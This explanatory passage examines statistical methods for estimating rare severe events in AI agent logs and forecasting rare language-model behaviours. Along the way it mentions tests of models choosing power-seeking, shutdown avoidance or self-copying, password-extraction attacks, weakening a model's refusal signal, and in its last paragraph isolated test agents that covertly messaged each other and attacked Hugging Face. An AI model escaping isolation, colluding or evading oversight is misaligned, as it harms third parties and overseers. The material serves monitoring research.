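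Errors can also vary with severity. In *FUSE* (2026), three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 records of how models handled attempts to misuse them. The model judge understated risk most in the records that the experts considered least safe. But when the experts scored 50 harmful responses, the judge's scores were closest to theirs on the most harmful content. An analyst therefore can't assume that a judge's errors in the tail resemble its errors elsewhere, or that they will be larger rather than smaller.

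### Correcting the count

If the error rates are known, an analyst can work back from the share of flagged calls to the true share of severe ones. Let θ be the true share, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. The share of calls flagged is

p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

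θ = (p − f) ÷ (s − f)

In the example, p is 0.109%, so the estimate is 0.009% ÷ 89.9%, or 100 severe calls in a million. The estimate is correct because the formula uses the exact error rates. If the analyst assumed a false-positive rate of 0.09%, the estimate would be 211 in a million, and at 0.11% it would be −11.

Suppose people measure the false-positive rate by checking 100,000 calls that aren't severe, and they find that the classifier flagged 100 of them. If its errors are independent, the standard error of the rate is 0.01 percentage points. This uncertainty alone gives the corrected count a standard error of about 111, which is more than the number of severe calls it is meant to estimate.

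*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s − f is small, meaning that the judge barely distinguishes the two kinds of case. For rare events, the correction can be unreliable even with a good judge. Here s − f is large, at 0.899, but the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, p and f.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a model to find similar pairs of comments in reviews of scientific papers, sets the estimate to zero when p is below f. This avoids a negative count, but in a log of agent actions, a reader could mistake the zero for evidence that nothing severe happened.

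The correction also fails if the detector flags nothing, because no correction can turn zero flags into a positive estimate. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, while human review found 23 distinct defects. The check missed these partly because it was poorly designed and responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. In a later set of 220 conversations, the model judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the check did not use those notes.

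Changes over time are easier to correct than levels. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, shows that if two populations have the same error rates, subtracting one flagged share from the other cancels the false positives and leaves the true difference multiplied by s − f, the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. If severe calls rise from 100 to 200 between two monthly logs of a million calls each, flags rise by about 90, and dividing by 0.899 gives the correct increase of 100. But chance variation in the roughly 1,000 false alarms each month gives the rise in flags a standard error of about 45, so even a doubling is only about two standard errors from zero. A new version of the judge or a new kind of task could easily change the false-positive rate enough to produce the same rise.

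A better approach is to narrow the search before classifying anything. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looked for mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports, applied its correction only to reports that an initial search had selected. An agent company could start with calls capable of serious harm, such as those that move money or delete data. If 10,000 calls pass this filter, including all 100 severe ones, the same classifier would flag 90 severe calls and about ten harmless ones. This assumes that the false-positive rate stays at 0.1%, but it would probably be higher because the filter selects harmless calls that look dangerous. If all 1,000 of the original false alarms pass the filter, the classifier would flag as many harmless calls as before.

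### Targeted human review

People could instead read all 1,090 flagged calls. If they judge correctly, they will find the 90 severe ones, which is enough to learn what went wrong in those calls and to say that at least 90 severe calls occurred. They won't find the ten severe calls that the classifier missed, which are spread among nearly a million unflagged calls. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged calls has about a 90% chance of containing none of the ten, and finding none would still leave a 95% upper limit of about 300 missed severe calls.

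Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest improve on simple random sampling by giving content with more views and higher risk scores a greater chance of selection. They then weight each item by the inverse of that chance, so the estimate isn't biased towards risky content. Using risk scores raised the share of violations in the samples by a factor of 6 to 11 compared with selecting by views alone. A language model labels the items, and people check a random subset.

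Selecting calls for review by risk score works badly when the score misses the severe cases entirely. Suppose reviewers read one in 10,000 of the lowest-scoring calls, and ten of those calls are severe. The reviewers will almost certainly see none of them, and if they do see one, it will count as 10,000 severe calls. Relying too heavily on the score also makes ordinary estimates less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising the score to the fourth power before using it to select items made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score unchanged.

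Reviewers make mistakes too. When two people read the same 80 conversations with the ordering agent, one flagged 15 and the other nine, with eight in common. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the conversations flagged by only one reader contained real defects that the other had missed. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a capable misaligned model could also produce harm that a model judge fails to detect, and review based on the judge's flags would miss it too.

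For privacy reasons, Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying API data by hand, although it checked Claude's classifications against internal data where possible. Its customers can read their own logs, so they are better placed to review the riskiest calls, but each sees only a small part of the tail.

### Calls that are extreme in both risk and autonomy

A risky action is more worrying if the agent also chose it without much human direction. In a million calls, 1,000 are in the top 0.1% by risk and 1,000 are in the top 0.1% by autonomy. If the two scores are independent, one call is expected to be in both groups (0.001 × 0.001 × 1,000,000). If a fifth of the calls in one group are also in the other, 200 calls are in both. Each group has 1,000 calls in either case, so a list of one group alone doesn't show how much the two overlap.

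Statisticians measure the overlap with the tail-dependence coefficient, χ. Kiriliouk, Segers and Warchoł (2014), in *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence*, define it as

χ = limit, as u → 1, of P(F_R(R) > u, given that F_A(A) > u)

Here R is a call's risk score, A is its autonomy score, and F_R and F_A give the share of calls at or below each score. With u = 0.999, the expression is the probability that a call in the top 0.1% by autonomy is also in the top 0.1% by risk. The coefficient χ is the value this probability approaches as u approaches 1. The example with 200 calls uses a limiting value of χ = 0.2 as the probability for the top 0.1%.

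To estimate χ, an analyst needs both scores for each call. The estimate is the number of calls in both top groups divided by the number in one of them. If each group has 1,000 calls and 200 are in both, the standard error is roughly 0.013 if calls are independent, or 0.04 with a design effect of ten. A log of 10,000 calls would have only ten in each group and two in both, so one more call in both would raise the estimate from 0.2 to 0.3. *Nonparametric estimator of the tail dependence coefficient* (Garcin and Nicolas, 2021) shows that choosing the size of the groups involves the same trade-off between bias and chance error as choosing a GPD threshold. If the groups are a fixed share of the data, collecting more data doesn't remove the bias.

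The overlap at one threshold can differ from the overlap among more extreme calls. If risk and autonomy were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, about 5% of the calls in the top 0.1% by autonomy would also be in the top 0.1% by risk, or around 50 calls in a million. For the top 0.001%, the overlap would be only about 1%. It keeps shrinking toward zero, so χ is zero, as it is for any two jointly normal variables that aren't perfectly correlated. In such cases, Kiriliouk and colleagues recommend also reporting a second coefficient, which measures how quickly the overlap shrinks. For jointly normal variables, it equals the ordinary correlation.

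It can be hard to tell whether two variables are tail dependent. Kiriliouk and colleagues tested 729 weeks of share prices for tail dependence in large losses. The test never rejected tail dependence between two banks, JP Morgan and Citibank, but always rejected it between JP Morgan and the technology company IBM. For Citibank and IBM, the result depended on the threshold.

Anthropic reports that the region of high risk and high autonomy is "sparsely populated but not empty". This describes cluster averages, which can't be used to estimate χ because a cluster that is moderate on both measures may still contain a few calls that are extreme on both. Scores for individual calls would be better, but the definition of χ assumes continuous measurements, and whole-number scores from 1 to 10 produce many ties. If 0.5% of calls score 8 or more and 0.05% score 9 or more, no cut-off selects the top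 0.1%. The analyst would have to compare the observed overlap at each available cut-off with the overlap expected under independence.

Claude assigns both scores, and it may rate an action as riskier because the agent seems to be acting alone. If so, extreme risk scores and extreme autonomy scores will tend to occur together even if extreme risk and extreme autonomy don't. Using separate judges, each told to ignore the other quality, would reduce this bias. Replacing the autonomy score with run length would avoid it, and would help show whether long runs are the harmful ones.

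### Risk that builds up over a sequence

Suppose an agent looks up a list of customers, saves it as a file and uploads the file to an outside server. Each step is routine, so each call might score 2 or 3 for risk, but together they could be a serious data leak. Adding the scores wouldn't reveal the leak, because an agent that reads a hundred harmless files would have a higher total.

Claude could see the system prompt and conversation history when it scored a call, so its scores may reflect some of what came before. But Anthropic couldn't link API requests into sessions, so it couldn't reconstruct how actions combined over time. A random sample of calls is also unlikely to contain all three steps of the leak.

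Risk can build up over a session even when the actions are unrelated. If each call independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm, a session with 100 calls has about a 1% chance. A session with 1,438 calls, the 99th percentile in *TraceLab*, has a 13% chance, even though every call in both sessions could correctly receive the same low risk score.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends measuring both individual steps and whole episodes, because averages can look safe even when an agent occasionally produces a catastrophic chain of actions. It also suggests recording how many steps an agent takes before its first violation. The Kaplan–Meier estimator suits this measure because it handles censored records, which here are sessions that end without a violation.

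*HINTBench* (2026) tests whether an auditor can tell if an agent's record is unsafe and identify the steps that made it so. The auditor receives complete records of agents working on harmless requests, with no attacker involved. The failures include mistaken payments and destructive operations. An auditor could be good at recognizing dangerous steps but poor at recognizing dangerous sequences, or the reverse.

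Zhang and colleagues found that the ordering agent's automated judge sometimes caught faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic, but almost never caught faults that depended on the whole conversation. In one test, a customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and then told the agent to confirm the order anyway. To recognize the danger, a judge has to compare the allergy with items added earlier. The scoring form had no category for many faults of this kind, so the result doesn't show that models can't recognize them. Such faults were also more common in the test conversations than they would be in ordinary use.

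An analyst who wants to measure this kind of risk should sample and score whole sessions, which leaves far fewer records in the tail. At 100 calls per session, a million calls make up only 10,000 sessions, and the top 0.1% contains ten. Scoring sessions would still miss the data leak if one agent saved the customer list on Monday and another uploaded it on Thursday.

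## How tail forecasts have performed on language models

Much of the evidence on tail forecasts comes from floods and finance, but a few studies have tested them on language models. A developer can test a model on a few thousand queries before release, and users may then send it billions. A harmful response that never appears in testing could appear every day after release, so researchers have tried to use small samples to forecast the worst responses in a large deployment.

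### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds to it with a particular unwanted behaviour. This probability distinguishes queries that a count of failures would treat alike. For example, two queries may both get safe answers in testing even though one has a 1 in 200 chance of a harmful answer and the other has a 1 in a billion chance.

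Probabilities can't exceed 1, which makes the largest ones awkward to extrapolate. The researchers therefore convert each probability p into a score with no upper limit:

score = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.1% has a score of −1.93, 50% has 0.37 and 99% has 4.6. The method assumes that the highest scores have an exponential tail (a GPD with ξ = 0), so the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it to estimate the return level for n queries, which is the score that one query in n should exceed.

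Suppose the highest elicitation probability among 1,000 queries is 0.1%, the tenth highest is 0.001%, and the scores between them lie on a straight line. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then raises the highest score by 0.51.

| Share of queries above this level | Elicitation probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (observed) | 0.001% | −2.44 |
| 1 in 1,000 (observed) | 0.1% | −1.93 |
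| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 1.6% | −1.42 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 8.3% | −0.91 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 22% | −0.40 |

Jones and colleagues justify the straight line partly by analogy with training, where a model's average error falls as a power law as developers use more computing power. They suggest that searching more queries for the worst one is a similar optimization. The analogy is loose, so the case for the method depends on how well it forecasts.

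### Results of the tests

The first tests covered 19 pieces of dangerous biological or chemical information. For each one, a model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries meant to elicit it, and the researchers removed any query that already contained a key word from the answer. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and in one test for up to 500,000.

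The second set of tests used 107 multiple-choice questions on whether a model would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered them under about 100,000 system prompts, which are the instructions a developer gives a model for a particular product. The table compares the straight-line method with a simpler one that fits a lognormal curve. Each figure is the average absolute difference between the logarithm of the forecast and the logarithm of the true value.

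| Forecast | Straight line | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: highest probability for any query | 1.67 | 2.37 |
| Dangerous information: share of queries above a high probability | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Dangerous information: chance of at least one target answer | 1.29 | 2.52 |
| Misaligned choices: highest probability for any system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.10 |

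According to Anthropic's summary of *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That accuracy is enough to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-hundred risk, but not to set a precise limit.

The straight line's advantage over the lognormal was smaller on the questions where a forecast mattered most, those where no sampled prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. On these questions, the average error in the probability itself was 0.14 for the straight line and 0.18 for the lognormal. When the researchers combined ten questions into one measure, the straight line did slightly worse than the lognormal, with an error of 0.07 compared with 0.06.

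Most of the tests on dangerous information measured the probability of one exact sentence, which can be calculated from the model's output probabilities without sampling, although a differently worded answer would satisfy a real user just as well. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. When every query in the sample had a probability below 50% but at least one in the larger set was above 50%, the forecast correctly exceeded 50% three-quarters of the time.

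The tests extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude, from 100 queries to nearly 100,000. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but checking that directly would be too expensive.

### Why the forecasts are usually too high

For individual multiple-choice questions, 24% of the straight-line forecasts were too low, compared with over 90% of the lognormal ones. When Jones and colleagues used the straight-line method to choose between two models for generating test queries, they found that it tended to overestimate, and by more in longer forecasts. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains this by dividing the forecast error into a rank term, a curvature term, an occupancy term and a remainder.

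The rank term is present even if the tail is perfectly exponential. The method places the highest of 1,000 scores at the one-in-1,000 level, but the highest score is on average further out than that. The tenth-highest score is almost exactly at the level its rank implies, so the fitted line tilts upward. Chance scatter among the ten highest scores tilts it further, because the regression treats the scores as exact.

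If scores follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the forecast exceeds the actual maximum by an average of 0.8 when the deployment is 10 times as large as the sample, 1.5 when it is 100 times as large, and 2.3 when it is 1,000 times as large. The forecast therefore rises about 32% too fast as the number of queries grows, which is why forecasts for larger deployments overshoot more. In the example with 1,000 queries, the overshoot at 100 times the sample would turn a true worst case of 8.3% into a forecast of about 17%.

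The curvature term depends on whether the tail is lighter or heavier than an exponential. A normal distribution has a lighter tail. Its one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 levels are 2.33 and 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. A straight line through them predicts 4.62 for the one-in-100,000 level, but the true value is 4.26, so curvature adds to the overestimate.

A heavier tail has the opposite effect. Suppose run lengths follow a power law with ξ = 0.8, where the one-in-100 run lasts 10 minutes and the one-in-1,000 run lasts 63. The line adds 53 minutes for each tenfold increase in rarity, so it predicts under three hours for the one-in-100,000 run. The true length is 42 hours. For a power law, the curvature term accounts for only part of an error this large, and the rest is in the remainder.

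Schwarzer and Niekum call the upward bias favourable to safety. Overestimating is better than false reassurance, but a company that acted on such forecasts might delay a safe model or restrict it unnecessarily. The forecasts are also too high only on average, and a heavy tail or a missing group of queries can make a forecast too low.

### A dangerous group missing from the sample

The occupancy term applies when a small group of unusually dangerous queries is absent from the sample but present in deployment. Suppose the group makes up one query in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the sample misses them, the forecast reflects only ordinary queries and can be far too low.

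Schwarzer and Niekum show that a forecast can underestimate the tail, using a model that has a secret password in its instructions and prompts that try to extract it. Most prompts were moderately effective, and a few were attacks optimized by computer. In one illustration, a line fitted to a sample of ordinary prompts predicted a worst-case leak probability of about 35%, but the actual worst case was about 93%.

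Fitting a full GPD, with ξ free to vary, would fix the forecast for the power-law run lengths because the sample contains evidence that the tail is heavy. It would not fix the password forecast, because if a sample contains no member of the dangerous group, its scores are the same as they would be if the group didn't exist, and any curve fitted to them gives the same forecast either way. The confidence interval can be narrow even when the forecast misses the group, since it too describes only the sampled queries.

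A larger sample helps. About 30,000 queries would give a 95% chance of including at least one from a group that makes up one in 10,000. But a single such query among the ten highest scores makes the fitted line erratic. For most of the ten highest scores to come from the group, the sample would need well over 100,000 queries, more than the deployment in this example receives. Searching for particular kinds of dangerous query is more practical if the developer knows what to look for.

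Schwarzer and Niekum also tried fine-tuning models, rather than changing the forecast, to reduce the gap between the forecast and actual worst cases. In an early version, the forecast became accurate partly because the model got worse, with a worst-case leak probability of about 98%. They then blocked training updates that would raise any prompt's risk. On a model with 0.6 billion parameters, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made the worst leaks far less likely. On one with 8 billion, the forecast improved by a factor of only about 1.4 in three training runs. The training data included the same kind of optimized attack as the test, so the experiment doesn't show that training can improve forecasts for a kind of attack nobody has thought of.

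### Hidden limits in real conversations

The password prompts were artificial, so the two researchers also tested the straight-line method on WildChat, a collection of about a million user conversations with ChatGPT. They repeatedly drew 5,000 conversations, forecast the highest score among 50,000, and compared that forecast with the actual maximum. The rank term predicts an average overshoot of 0.79 units, where one unit is the rise in score when the number of conversations grows by a factor of about 2.7.

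On average, the forecasts were too high by 1.85 units for the length of the assistant's response, 2.46 for a toxicity score, and 0.35 for the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. For one measure, the total improbability of all the words in a response, they were too low by 0.66 units.

Schwarzer and Niekum attribute the high forecasts for response length to an upper limit that wasn't visible in the samples. A time limit in an agent product could cause the same error. Suppose a product stops every run at 60 minutes. In a sample of 1,000 runs, the one-in-100 length is 20 minutes and the one-in-1,000 length is 40 minutes. A straight line then predicts 80 minutes for one run in 100,000, which is impossible. A GPD fit might also miss the limit, because a sample whose longest run is 40 minutes may contain no sign that the tail stops at 60.

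Some evidence suggests a hidden limit on response length. Long responses became increasingly likely to end as they approached the maximum, and larger samples didn't reduce the error to the level expected from the rank term alone. But drawing conversations without replacement reduced the overshoot from 1.85 units to 0.96, leaving much less that a hidden limit could account for.

Using more than ten scores didn't reliably help. With 500 scores, the forecast for response length became about 1.5 units too low, and the overshoot for the average improbability of each word grew from about 1.1 units to 6.7. An analyst would therefore have to test the method on each measure separately.

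### Measuring rare outputs with fewer samples

These forecasts require an elicitation probability for every sampled query, and measuring a small one takes a lot of computation. If a harmful answer has a probability of one in 100,000, a million samples will contain about ten, and the estimate will have a relative standard error of about 32%. Several 2026 papers describe ways to reduce this computation.

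Angell and colleagues first show that judging a model by a single answer to each request is misleading. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with safety training. When the model gave its single most likely response, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once.

They then use importance sampling, weakening the internal signal that makes the model refuse to create an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers. They weight each answer from the unsafe version by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. For example, a harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 10 under the unsafe one counts as 1/1,000 of a harmful answer. In their tests, this matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times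 fewer samples.

The estimates were very sensitive to wording. For one hateful request, the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% when another model rephrased the request. A test set with only one wording of each request could easily miss the dangerous versions.

Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case among unseen queries, using 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the other 70%. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was easy because the second group was only a little more than twice the size of the first and, with 25 rewordings per request, a random split would put versions of almost every request in both groups.

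*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare responses without building an unsafe model. The method generates many responses at once and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones, first by the model's internal activity and later by a harm score. It then copies responses in sparsely filled groups and drops some from crowded ones. To keep the estimate unbiased, the copies share the original's weight, so one response with a weight of 1/1,000 can become ten with weights of 1/10,000 each.

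One test used a small story-writing model whose chance of producing a toxic story from one prompt was about 1.2 in 100,000. With 14,336 samples per run, the best version of the tested method needed about half as many samples as direct sampling for the same precision, but its estimates had a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000, larger than the probability itself. The method of Angell and colleagues had a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000, compared with the 2.9 expected from direct sampling, so its large reductions in sample count don't carry over to every model and behaviour. The reference value for the probability is also uncertain by more than a quarter, because it comes from about 13 toxic stories in a million samples.

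The method's main advantage may be that its samples remain usable when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made the event about six times as common. The best version of their method gave an estimate within about 1% of the reference. The importance-sampling estimate was 58% too low because its samples were concentrated on the original, narrower event.

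*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) studied another small story model, which normally writes text that young children can read. The method repeatedly rewrites the end of a story, accepts or rejects each change in a way that favours hard-to-read text, and then reweights the stories to recover the model's normal distribution. It generated about as much text as 4.2 million direct samples would, and measured outcomes orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling could. Many of the extreme stories repeated a syllable dozens of times. The main results cover a single prompt, and the researchers expect the most extreme estimates to be right only to within an order of magnitude.

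### What carries over to agent logs

The rank term comes from the fitting method rather than from language models, so it also affects forecasts of run length. If run lengths have a power-law tail, their logarithms have an exponential tail, so an analyst would fit the line to the logarithms. With ξ = 0.8, a forecast for 100 times as many runs as were sampled would be too long by a factor of about 3.4 on average. The GPD methods described earlier use more of the data and avoid this bias, but they have other errors.

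A company could run a similar test on its own logs with little effort. It could sample 1% of its users from one week, forecast the longest run among all users that week, and compare the forecast with the actual longest run. Because all the data would come from the same week, this would test the extrapolation to a larger number of runs separately from any change in behaviour over time. As with the bootstrap, the company should sample whole users rather than single turns.

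Forecasting next month's runs is harder. Jones and colleagues kept the model and the distribution of queries fixed and varied only the number of queries, but agent companies change their models and products, and their users change too. A dangerous group may also be missing from an agent log because it doesn't exist yet. For example, if a hospital starts using an agent in March, no February sample, however large, can include its runs.

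Logs also contain less information than the elicitation probabilities in these studies. A developer can calculate that a query had a 1 in 200 chance of a harmful answer even if the model answered safely. A log records only what happened, so a turn that nearly ended in deleted files looks like any other successful turn. A judge can score logged actions for risk, but those scores are not probabilities of harm. Run length is easier to use because every turn has a length, and the longest ordinary runs provide some information about extreme ones.

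The efficient sampling methods would be difficult to apply to agents. Angell and colleagues tested single responses from models that don't write out their reasoning first, and they needed access to the models' parameters. They suggest extending the method to longer exchanges by simulating the user and multiplying the sampling weights from each response, but those products can quickly become unstable. Suppose the logarithm of each step's weight varies independently and normally with a standard deviation of 0.5. After one step, 1,000 weighted samples estimate an average about as precisely as 780 direct samples. After 40 steps, about 22,000 weighted samples are needed to match one direct sample. Each sample would also require a safe copy of the files, websites and other systems that the agent could change.

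## Whether extreme runs give early warning

Anthropic argues that the longest Claude Code turns reveal its most ambitious uses and "point to where autonomy is heading". If so, people who oversee agents could watch the tail and learn of a change before it reached ordinary use. That argument depends on five premises:

1. The longest runs show how much latitude people give agents.
2. Today's extreme use becomes ordinary use later.
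3. Serious harm happens mostly in long runs.
4. Overseers can detect a change in the tail soon enough to act.
5. The tail stays informative after they start acting on it.

The premise about harm matters only if the tail is used to warn of danger, but the other four premises must hold even if the tail is used only to warn that people are delegating more work.

### Latitude and the "deployment overhang"

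A 45-minute run normally shows that someone let an agent work for 45 minutes. Anthropic goes further and infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people let them exercise, partly by comparing run lengths with METR's tests of what models can do. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, the 99.9th percentile run lasted about 42 minutes, a seventh as long.

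But the two figures have different units. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon in terms of how long human experts need for a task. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 50%, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The five hours therefore measure how long the work would take a person, while the 42 minutes measure how long the agent runs. If an agent works seven times as fast as a person, it does about five hours of human work in 42 minutes, and the two figures agree.

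Anthropic warns that the metrics aren't directly comparable and says in a footnote that it doesn't attempt to reason across them. The main text still concludes that together they suggest models are given less latitude than they can handle, but the footnote's caution is better justified.

Converting both figures to human time wouldn't settle the question, because one measures what people ask a model to do and the other measures what it can do. When an agent fixes a postcode check in four minutes, the run is short because the task is small, not because the developer restricted the agent. People also want a better than 50% chance of success. With b = 1 and a five-hour horizon, the chance of success reaches 80% only for tasks that would take a human 75 minutes or less, and 95% only for tasks of about 16 minutes or less. Someone who delegates only tasks of 16 minutes or less may therefore be making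 full use of what the model can do reliably.

The horizon has since grown much faster than any published run length. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. SWE-chat's 99.9th percentile for January to September was 55 minutes, with no clear growth. Dividing the 27-hour horizon by that run length would give an "overhang" of almost 30 to 1, up from 7 to 1. Some of that increase could be real, but it could also come from the new set of tasks, or from faster models that finish larger jobs in the same 55 minutes.

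The level of the horizon is uncertain too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that only about 230 tasks covered the range from one second to over 20 hours, and that confidence intervals were often a factor of two in both directions. Reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that a systematic error in the human task times as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The overhang inference uses the level, which is therefore less reliable than the trend.

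Equal ratios of human time don't represent equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks with a flexible curve. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond that. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

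A more basic objection is that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, extrapolated from benchmark scores for September 2026, with horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work. The benchmark horizon is 133 and 177 times as long as the internal ones, which are about 12 and nine minutes. If those figures are right, people who let agents run for 42 minutes might already be giving them too much autonomy. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam matches the models, and real work may include requests that nobody could complete, which would lower the internal horizons. But even a 33-fold disagreement about what models can do leaves little basis for measuring how far people's use of them falls short of their capability.

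Anthropic's other evidence for an overhang comes from internal use, where Claude's success on the hardest tasks doubled while staff intervened less. That could equally mean that staff gave Claude more latitude as it improved, in which case there would be no overhang.

Anthropic's June study measured latitude more directly, by classifying who made each decision in a session. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Claude took about 16 actions per turn when it made over 80% of the planning decisions, compared with about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions. So longer turns do go with more latitude. But the 99.9th percentile turn lasts about 60 times as long as the median, and a twofold difference in average actions explains little of that gap. Slow tools and bigger jobs probably explain more.

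The model also affects when a turn ends. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. If Anthropic trained Claude to ask fewer questions, the tail would lengthen without any change in what users intended to allow. Anthropic describes autonomy as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product", and the longest runs reflect all three. Isolating the user's part would require logs that record permissions and the reason each turn stopped.

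### Whether extreme use spreads

If extreme use becomes ordinary, a length that one run in 1,000 reaches today should later be reached by one in 100, and eventually by a typical run. Suppose the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes, the tail is a power law with ξ = 0.8, and every run lengthens by 4.3% a week, the average rise in Anthropic's series that autumn. An overseer would then have plenty of warning, because 45 minutes would take about 44 weeks to become the 99th percentile, and a median that starts at 45 seconds would take almost two years to reach it.

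The published run lengths don't show long runs spreading from extreme users to ordinary ones. Anthropic's 99.9th percentile nearly doubled, but nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about level, and SWE-chat's median was roughly level over nine months. New users could have hidden a spread among existing ones, which only tracking a fixed cohort would reveal. Extreme use may also stay rare, just as some programmers have always left jobs running overnight while most computer users have never needed to.

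Task size is a better example of extreme behaviour spreading. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users had sent a task that would take a person more than eight hours. By May 2026, a quarter had. Users were also sending more requests each, but that probably explains only part of the rise. However, task size measures how much work people ask for, not how long agents run.

Johnston and colleagues present OpenAI's own staff as a preview of "what agentic AI use may look like in the future". Staff are far ahead of other users. By June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of the text that staff generated with Codex and ChatGPT, measured in tokens. The share was 63.3% among users in outside organizations and 16.5% among individual users. Fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex in the previous four weeks.

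The same paper gives a good reason to doubt the preview. It argues that if adoption depended only on what the models can do, these groups would use them in similar ways, since they all have access to the same models. The large differences suggest that access to files, management expectations, skills and review processes matter too. Most workplaces may never match OpenAI's unlimited use, training and in-house expertise.

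Cost is another obstacle. Gear Live (2026), citing figures OpenAI published about its researchers, reports that the median researcher using coding agents consumed over $600 of tokens a day by mid-August, and the 90th percentile over $7,000. Agents put in about 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human work. Over 250 working days, the median comes to over $150,000 a year, which is more than most employers would pay for one person's software. Lower prices could change that, and the timing of any spread would then depend on prices at least as much as on trust.

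Within OpenAI, use did keep moving toward the extremes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes researchers giving agents more complex and longer-running tasks between January and August 2026, although they rarely handed over high-level planning. This shows that heavy users come to use agents more heavily, which is easier to establish than whether such use spreads to everyone else. To test for that spread, a company could pick a run length, such as September's 99.9th percentile, and publish, for each later month, the share of users who exceeded it at least once and the number of turns per user.

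### Harm and the length of a run

Longer runs contain more actions, and each action is a chance for something to go wrong. A long run is therefore more dangerous than a short one, but short runs may still cause most of the harm because there are so many of them.

*TraceLab* reports an average of 10.8 tool calls per request, with a 90th percentile of 30 and a 99th of 113. If the tail is a power law, these figures imply a ξ of about 0.58. As a rough estimate, the top 1% of requests would then contain about a quarter of all tool calls, and the top 0.1% about 9%. If every call were equally risky, the top 0.1% of requests would also cause about 9% of the harm. That is about 90 times their share of requests, so they would be a sensible place to look first, but the other 91% of the harm would come from other requests. For the longest runs to cause most of the harm, the risk of each call would have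 to rise with the length of the run.

Extreme runs might give early warning, because an agent that can't finish its task keeps running and may also try things that nobody would have approved. The most detailed evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

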